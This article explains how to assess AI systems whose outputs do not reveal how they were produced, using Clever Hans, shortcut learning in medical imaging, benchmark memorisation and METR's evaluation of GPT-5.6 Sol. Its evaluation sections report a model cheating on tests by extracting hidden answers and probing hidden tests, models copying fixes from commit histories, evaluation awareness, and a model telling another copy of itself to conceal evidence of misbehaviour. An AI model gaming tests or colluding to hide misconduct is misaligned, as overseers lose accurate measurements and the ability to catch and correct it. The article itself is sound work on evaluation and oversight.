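# Assessing the risks and benefits of AI when its outputs do not show how they were produced

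## What an output shows and what it leaves out

An assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a judgement about the good and harm it is likely to do, usually made before someone buys, releases or approves it. Most assessments rest on how many test cases with known answers the system gets right. Today's systems are mostly neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings come from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Two of them can reach the same answers by different methods. The difference may never show while conditions match those of the test, but if conditions change, one system may keep working while the other fails.

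Psychologists ran into this problem long before computers. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse called Hans in Berlin. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and appeared to add, read, know the calendar and recognise musical tones. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out fraud. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and reported finding none. Many people took the report to mean that the horse could think, though the thirteen men had never claimed this.

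The psychologist Carl Stumpf took up the case that autumn. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran experiments between 13 October and 29 November 1904 and described them in *Clever Hans* (published in German in 1907). When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody had seen it. To test him on sums, two people each whispered one number in his ear, so that neither knew the total. He got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

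Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the horse's hoof, which prompted Hans to start tapping. When he reached the expected number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times, and when he asked for 3 plus 4 but moved at 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

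People could not tell from the taps alone whether Hans, the horse, was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner's head. A horse that could calculate would have been most useful when nobody knew the answer, but Hans failed on those questions.

### Output, process and the evidence for each

An AI system's *output* is whatever it delivers, such as a prediction, text, code or an action. The *process* is everything that led to the output, including training, the computation inside the model (the trained network), and the steps and tools the system used. An *output test* is any check that uses only inputs and outputs, such as an error rate or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). *Process evidence* is evidence about how an output was produced, such as logs, training records, a model's written reasoning and measurements of its internal values.

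By these definitions, most of Pfungst's trials were output tests. He changed what Hans could see and what the questioner knew, and counted taps, without examining anything inside the horse. Output tests can therefore reveal a good deal about a process if the tester changes the right condition. The September commission had watched the same horse but had not tried questions to which nobody knew the answer. It was also assessing a different *claim*, meaning the precise statement that an assessment should support or refute. Stumpf writes in his introduction to Pfungst's book that the earlier question was whether anyone was playing tricks, and the later one was "What is the mechanism of the process?"

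For some systems, no choice of input would reveal how the output was produced. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two small networks, one with internal loops and one in which signals only run forward, that respond to inputs in the same way at a chosen delay. They differ in how far their parts work as a single whole. On the paper's measure of this, the looped network scores 0.28 bits and the other scores zero. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks, however many trials are run. Recording from one internal unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Internal access has limits too, because in some networks a recording that omits several units leaves a third of the measured quantity undetermined, however long it runs.

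*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. In one, the symmetry of the face is part of the internal organisation, which shows in how the picture changes when someone alters the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. The other, trained by a standard method, produces the two sides through separate, tangled pathways. Someone who only looks at the picture does not need to know this, but the difference could matter to a developer who wants to train the network further, since further training changes the weights.

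Two networks with similar scores rarely give the same answer in every case. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same further training. By the end, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, but their internals still differed, and the members of a pair gave different answers on 2.7% of cases. Each network was wrong only about 1.5% of the time, so if both figures come from the same cases, the members of a pair must have made almost all their errors on different ones. A buyer who compared only the scores would call the networks equivalent, but choosing one over the other would change who is affected by the errors.

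Inspecting an AI system's internals does not necessarily remove the need to test it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical analysis of very simple networks, finds that the same internal representations can support different functions, and that a single function can arise from different representations.

### An invented example: a tool for chest X-rays

In a hypothetical example, a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 500 are urgent. A vendor offers a tool that flags urgent images so that a radiologist reads them first. In the vendor's test, the tool flagged 90% of the urgent cases and 10% of the rest.

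The tool may have reached those figures by relying on the appearance of the lungs, or it may have relied mainly on a marker that portable scanners leave in the image. Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too sick to move, so the marker and urgency tended to go together in the vendor's data. A cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general is called a *shortcut*. The jerk of the head was a shortcut for Hans, and real medical tools have relied on shortcuts too.

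The hospital considering the purchase uses one kind of scanner for every patient. The marker there does not indicate how sick a patient is, and a tool that relied on it would flag only 40% of urgent cases.

| Invented figures | Tool relies on the lungs | Tool relies mainly on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test: share of urgent cases flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Vendor's test: share of other cases flagged | 10% | 10% |
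| Buyer: urgent cases flagged in a year | 450 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Buyer: urgent cases missed in a year | 50 | 300 |

The vendor's results fit both columns equally well, though a trial on the buyer's own images might separate them.

The hospital cannot count the 90% as a known benefit and weigh the unknown process against it as a separate risk. In the invented figures, the tool benefits the urgent patients whose images a radiologist reads sooner, who number either 450 or 200. The risk falls on the urgent patients the tool passes over, who number either 50 or 300. The same 250 patients make up the difference in both counts, so any doubt about the process is an equal doubt about the benefit. Those 250 could even be worse off than with no tool, because if it still flags 10% of the 9,500 other images, 950 patients who are not urgent go ahead of them in the queue.

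Refusing the tool is also risky. If the tool does rely on the lungs, a hospital that refuses it leaves 450 urgent patients a year waiting their turn.

### Why the vendor may be unable to say

The hospital can then ask the vendor which cue the tool relies on. The vendor may know, for instance, that most of the urgent images in its training data came from portable scanners, but prefer not to tell a customer. A contract or a regulator can end this kind of secrecy by requiring disclosure. But the vendor may also not know which cue the tool uses, and then requiring disclosure won't help. *Opacity* is the condition in which people cannot say why a system gave an output, even after inspecting it.

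Writers on the subject often use "opacity" more loosely. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) counts any barrier to knowledge or understanding as opacity, and notes that the barrier can depend on who is looking. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, list intentional concealment and technical illiteracy as sources of opacity alongside the size of the model. A buyer such as a hospital needs different remedies for these. Disclosure deals with concealment, and an outside expert can make up for the hospital's lack of technical knowledge but cannot overcome the opacity caused by a model's size.

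Hatherley and colleagues also borrow a distinction from Anders Søgaard's work on the philosophy of machine learning. *Training opacity* means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, such as its weights. *Inference opacity* means that experts cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. The vendor of the invented X-ray tool faces training opacity if it cannot trace how thousands of past images produced weights that respond to the marker. It faces inference opacity if it cannot say whether the marker or the lungs made the tool flag a particular patient.

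We may understand how a model computes an answer without knowing how training produced its weights, or the reverse. Training usually adjusts the weights in small steps, a few examples at a time, and the result can depend on the order of the examples. If nobody recorded that order, even a model with only two weights is opaque as to its training, although anyone can follow how it computes an answer. In a model built from millions of simple counts, a person can work out any one number from the data by hand but still be unable to hold enough of them in mind to explain why the model gave the answer it did.

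A person can see every step of a computation and still not understand it. For example, an X-ray enters a neural network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and, in a common design, passes on the sum if it is above zero. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on until the network produces a single number. If that number is high enough, the tool flags the image.

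A computer can print every one of these steps, and anyone with a calculator can check any line. But the printout would run to millions of lines, none of them labelled "marker" or "lung". Any influence the marker had may be spread over thousands of weights that are also used to process ribs, hearts and the edges of the picture. A unit's position within its layer is also uninformative, because ten units can be arranged in more than 3.5 million orders and the network still computes the same thing, as long as each unit keeps its connections. The hospital wants to know whether the tool would have flagged this patient without the marker. The printout contains all the arithmetic for the case that occurred, but someone still has to find a description of it that is short enough to understand and accurate enough to answer that question.

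Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice, where people could understand a system but lack the time or skill, from opacity in principle, where no user or developer is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Opacity in practice is hard to dispute, especially since, as they point out, developers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. Their claim about opacity in principle is more open to doubt, because one of their grounds for it is that the mathematics may not be known yet, and it may become known later.

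### Judging one output and judging a system

How much this matters depends on what the assessor is judging. If a competent person can check a single output, the assessor doesn't need to know how it was produced. For example, a radiologist who opens a flagged image can see whether the lung has collapsed. If it has, the flag was right, and the patient gains the same hour whether the tool responded to the lung or to the marker.

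A decision to buy the tool covers every image it will process, including those from next year's patients, and most of these will never get such a prompt check. If the hypothetical tool relies on the lungs, it flags 1,400 images a year, 450 urgent and 950 not, and leaves 8,600 in the ordinary queue. The urgent cases it misses are among those 8,600, which nobody checks early because the tool didn't flag them. Similarly, Hatherley and colleagues treat explaining a whole model and explaining one of its outcomes as separate problems. A good explanation of why the tool flagged one patient may provide little information about the patients it didn't flag.

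People also have less opportunity to check individual outputs when systems act on their own. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human operator reviews the video, sees no weapon, and the mistake goes no further. If the same component is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, nobody checks the output before it takes effect, and the people who deploy the weapon can rely only on what they learned about the system beforehand.

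## Good results from bad processes, and the reverse

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. With these predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill. On one set of patient records, neural networks did much better than logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and adds up the results. The networks had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

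The project still decided not to use the neural networks on real patients. Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A model that picked up this pattern would predict the deaths in the records more accurately. But a hospital that relied on it to decide whom to admit would send asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

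The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because the simpler method had learned it from the data. Nobody found the rule inside the networks. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might have learned to rate them as low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

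About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained a model that adds up the effects of each patient feature and a few pairs of features. Each effect is shown on a graph, so a doctor can see how much it raises or lowers the predicted risk. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression. Its graphs showed lower risk for patients with asthma, as before, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive treatment. In a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds heart disease to the list and writes that the 1990s network had probably learned these patterns as well. The rule-based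 method had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns.

A trial at another hospital might not have revealed the asthma problem, because that hospital probably sent asthma patients to intensive care too. The predictions would have stayed accurate until doctors started acting on them. A readable model helps only if someone knows enough medicine to recognise a wrong graph.

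### COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks relied on. In their first dataset, the 408 images of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 images of patients without it came from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

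DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks were almost perfect on new images from the sources they had trained on, but much worse on images from elsewhere. AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the second dataset because its images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, but networks trained on it also did badly on images from elsewhere.

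Because the fall in accuracy did not show which cues the network used, the researchers applied attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. These methods sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the side markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. In the image from the patient without COVID-19, the new marker raised the network's predicted probability of the disease from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

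The opposite swap had less effect. After the image with COVID-19 received the other marker, the network still predicted a nearly 99% probability of COVID-19, so it must have had other cues for that image, some of which may have been medical. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make images without COVID-19 look as if they had it, and it changed the lungs as well as the markers.

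Some shortcuts may also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in images from both datasets, networks could identify a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both sites, a network that recognises men will do better than chance at both, even if it cannot detect the disease. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They tested their own networks, so their results are strong evidence about this way of collecting data but weaker evidence about any particular published system.

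Medical AI now includes agents, which carry out several steps and use tools. An agent might read an X-ray, look up the patient's records and consult a guideline before suggesting a diagnosis. If it misread the X-ray but reached the right diagnosis from a note in the records, a score for correct diagnoses would not reveal the error. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of such systems and found that most emphasise measures such as accuracy and AUC, and less consistently check which tools an agent chose, whether its evidence can be traced or how it recovers from errors.

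### Correct code from memory

A language model can produce correct work because the answer was in its training data. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault in real open-source software, along with the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. The model writes a fix and succeeds if the repaired software passes tests hidden from the model. But the original fixes are public, and AI developers often train models on public code.

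OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model in its analysis could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. OpenAI used one model to question three others about each problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification code, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

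OpenAI first suspected this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2 added it anyway. Its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, included a guess at which version of the software had introduced the setting. A reviewer who saw only the code would have seen a correct fix and might have credited the model with unusually good judgement about what users needed.

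OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen in training, but the audit does not establish how many points this adds to a model's score.

A model can also look up the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped a related benchmark called SWE-bench Pro after finding models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. These histories record every past change to the code and can include the fix a model is supposed to write.

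### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

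METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it submitted unfinished work with code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

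| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates are for the same model on the same tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest roughly level with the estimate for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at almost seven weeks of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

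None of the three methods is clearly right. When a model cheats, we do not learn whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different prompts might have produced different estimates.

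The best way to count cheating may also depend on the claim being tested. A company that wants to know how much programming it can hand over to a model should count a stolen answer as a failure, but someone assessing whether the model could break into computer systems should take it seriously as evidence of skill.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

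### When tests reject correct work

Output tests can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of them had faults in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for a highly capable model or person.

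In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One such problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematics program. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one, so models often fixed that one and failed because of the other two.

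OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, and bad tests may account for much of the gap between that and 100%. A score well above 84% might be a sign that the model has memorized the answers.

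OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. Some tests again rejected correct work, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

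The best models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lenient, or because it guessed what they required or had seen the answer. It may also have failed other broken tasks with correct code. We cannot tell from the score alone how far these errors offset each other.

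### Behaviour that changes under test

The models in these cases would presumably have behaved the same way if nobody had been testing them. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change its behaviour. A language model might notice that a request looks artificial and act more cautiously than it would with a real user. The test would then accurately record behaviour that does not occur in normal use.

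METR reports "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. Situational awareness is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. METR gives no rate for this, and a model may recognise a test without acting any differently. A tester would have to run the same task with and without the signs of a test to find out whether the model's behaviour changes.

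That comparison is difficult because tests are often much simpler than real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might find the same news in a colleague's email, among messages about lunch and a document on fire safety. It would have to work out what the email meant, and it would have tools to act on it. They argue that a model's answer to the questionnaire is unlikely to represent what the agent would do, though they concede that the evidence is preliminary.

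Evaluation awareness also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took the fact that OpenAI had caught these as a reassuring sign that it would also detect more dangerous tendencies. This seems too generous, because clumsy misbehaviour is easier to catch than careful misbehaviour. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

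### Signs to look for

A fall in accuracy at a new site is a common sign of a shortcut, but it can also happen because the new images are harder to classify. X-rays printed in scientific papers may tend to show COVID-19 clearly, whereas the Spanish hospitals labelled their images by laboratory tests, whether or not the disease was visible. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Accuracy still fell, as it did when they used simpler models. An assessor who has not made checks like these should be slower to blame a shortcut.

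Another sign is a high score that someone could get without the information the task is supposed to require. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network that reached an AUC of 0.931 on X-rays from two hospital systems combined. Ranking the same patients only by the average pneumonia rate in their hospital system, without looking at the images, reached 0.861. Within each hospital system, where knowing the hospital system doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A buyer can ask a vendor for separate results from each site without needing access to the model.

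An assessor can also check the test data for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If one of these classifiers can separate patients with COVID-19 from the rest, a medical model could do so in the same way. The classifiers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a widely available dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as the position of the patient's shoulders.

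The hospital in the invented example could itself try removing information, by taking 100 urgent images that the tool had flagged and covering the lungs with a grey patch. If the tool still flagged most of them, it would have to be relying on something else in the image. If it stopped flagging them, it might have been relying on the lungs, but the patch might also have changed the tool's output because no real X-ray looks like that. To tell these apart, the hospital could put patches of the same size elsewhere on the images, much as DeGrave and colleagues compared swapped markers with random patches.

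If an agent solves a task implausibly fast, the run is worth investigating. Copying a fix from a project's history takes a few steps, while finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair usually takes many more. Models often work faster than people, so the assessor should compare the run with the same model's other attempts at tasks of similar difficulty. If the run is far shorter, the assessor needs to see which files the model opened and which commands it ran, because the finished code may look the same whether the model copied the fix or worked it out.

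## Deciding whether output tests are enough

Before choosing tests, an assessor should write down the claim the tests have to support. "The tool is safe" is too vague. "The tool flags at least 85% of urgent X-rays from this hospital's scanners" is precise enough to check by counting. "The tool relies on the lungs" is also precise, but it is about how the tool produces its output, and a hospital that has established the 85% figure may not need to know whether the tool relies on the lungs.

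Four questions help the assessor decide whether output tests can support a claim:

1. Can someone check each output by itself before relying on it?
2. Do the tests resemble real use?
3. How rare and how severe is the harm that people fear?
4. Could the system's behaviour depend on whether someone is testing it?

If people can check every output, they need no other evidence that the outputs are right. Otherwise, output tests may still be enough if they resemble real use, if there are enough of them to detect a harm as rare as the one people fear, and if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. When any of these conditions fails, the assessor needs evidence of how the system produces its outputs or must make a more modest claim.

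### Outputs that people can check one by one

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs come with a version in the programming language Lean, which lets a computer check them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* explains.

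To use Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions or theorems it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof that passes is equally good whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess, so a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can ignore how the proof was produced.

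The kernel cannot check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this when translating a problem may state a different and much easier theorem, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it. On its Lean Reservoir page, the *Formal Conjectures* project, which collects open problems in Lean, asks contributors to fix "misformalisations" of this kind. A person therefore still has to read the statement, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

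OpenAI supplied a Lean proof for each of the ten results it published on 1 August 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In the October release, only 127 of the 372 solved problems had such a proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Three withdrawals are too few to estimate an error rate, especially as mathematicians had barely begun to read the other manuscripts.

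Experts can check an ordinary written proof too, but perhaps not in time to be useful. Many of the October papers run to more than 100 pages. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read one about a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results and got the answer that it was "a serious hallucination". These reactions don't prove that a paper is wrong, but they suggest that someone who needed to rely on one of these results soon would have trouble checking it without a Lean version.

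Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show where its ideas came from. In September OpenAI said that the model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Information Age reports that two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Checking the proof cannot settle the dispute, because the model could have produced the same proof with or without their data and ideas. An investigator would need records of what information the model had received.

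A reader also cannot tell from the successful proofs how reliable the model is. If it solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, its success rate was roughly 9%. Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI has not released data about the problems the model failed to solve, so someone with a new problem cannot judge whether it resembles the solved ones or the failed ones.

### A trial on the buyer's own images

Nobody promptly checks the X-rays that the hypothetical tool leaves in the ordinary queue, so the hospital has to rely on tests. The vendor ran its tests on images from other hospitals. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) gives an example of the risk. Google built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In real clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off centre, and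 the system did much worse or could not read them at all.

The hospital in the invented example can run the tool on 50 of its own urgent X-rays, taken consecutively so that nobody can pick the easy ones. A radiologist should decide which images are urgent without seeing the tool's output. At 500 urgent cases a year, collecting 50 would take about five weeks, or the hospital could use last year's images. The tool should flag about 45 of the 50 if it relies on the lungs, but only about 20 if it relies mainly on the marker.

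These numbers will vary by chance, typically by the square root of n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of images and p is the share the tool flags in the long run. For 50 images, this is about 2 for a tool that flags 90% and about 3.5 for one that flags 40%. If the hospital takes 33 or more flags as a sign that the tool works there, it will misjudge either kind of tool less than once in 5,000 trials.

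The trial measures only how many urgent cases the tool flags, so both guesses about the process could be wrong. A result of 33 out of 50 would fit neither guess well. But the hospital would still have learned that the tool misses about a third of its urgent patients, which matters most to the purchase. The trial should also include non-urgent images, since a tool that flagged everything would score 50 out of 50.

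The result applies only to the scanners and patients in the trial. If the hospital later buys different scanners, it needs to test the tool on new images. A trial like this also cannot show what happens once staff act on the tool's output. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was dangerous because staff could have acted on it. To detect that kind of harm, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) records a related objection, that accurate predictions may not improve patients' health because people respond differently to a machine's output than to their own judgement.

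Sometimes no such trial is possible. A hospital that sees a condition twice a year would need 25 years to collect 50 cases. If a tool predicts who will develop cancer within a decade, nobody can score its predictions for today's patients until the decade is over. The trial may itself cause the harm it tests for, as it could if someone gave an AI agent access to a real power grid to find out whether it would attack. Developers may also replace the model before the trial ends.

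### Rare harms and the rule of three

Fifty images are enough to distinguish a tool that flags 90% of urgent cases from one that flags 40%, but too few to learn much about a failure that happens once in thousands of uses. Suppose the invented tool sometimes drops an image from the queue, so nobody reads it. The hospital runs many tests, sees no dropped images, and wants to know how common the failure could still be.

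Let p be the chance of a failure on each image. The chance that the tool handles one image correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent images correctly is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failures is very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would give such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies this equation:

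(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time for the invented hospital to take that many X-rays |
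|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 11 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Under 4 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 years |

The bound is the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% is how often the method gives a bound that is high enough, not the chance that this particular tool is below the bound. With one failure in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 47,000 images to get back to 1 in 10,000.

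The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If 30,000 X-rays came from 3,000 patients, with ten nearly identical images of each, the hospital might have the equivalent of only about 3,000 independent tests and a bound of 1 in 1,000. The same problem arises when a tester asks a language model one question in ten slightly different wordings.

The tests also have to be representative, with the same mix of situations as real use. This assumption fails when someone attacks the system, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes it misbehave and then uses it repeatedly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests of inputs and outputs do not reliably find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's restrictions, or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. A model could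 pass 30,000 ordinary tests and still fail every time an attacker used the trigger.

The bound needs to be lower when the harm is more severe or people use the system more often. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the tool could lose one image a year at this hospital. A chatbot with the same rate and 100 million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day. For a harm that might kill many people at once, even 1 in a million could be too high, and few assessors can run the three million realistic tests needed to establish that bound.

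Making a failure less severe may be easier than proving that it is rare. If the hospital counts the images in the queue every evening, it will notice a missing X-ray within a day. A dropped image would then delay a patient's care by hours instead of going unread for good, and the hospital could reasonably accept a much weaker bound on how often images are dropped.

### Systems that may respond to the test

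More tests do not help if the system can detect something that is present in every test but often missing in real use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must cross a 100-square grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge over the lava in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in real use, where the lava is just as dangerous.

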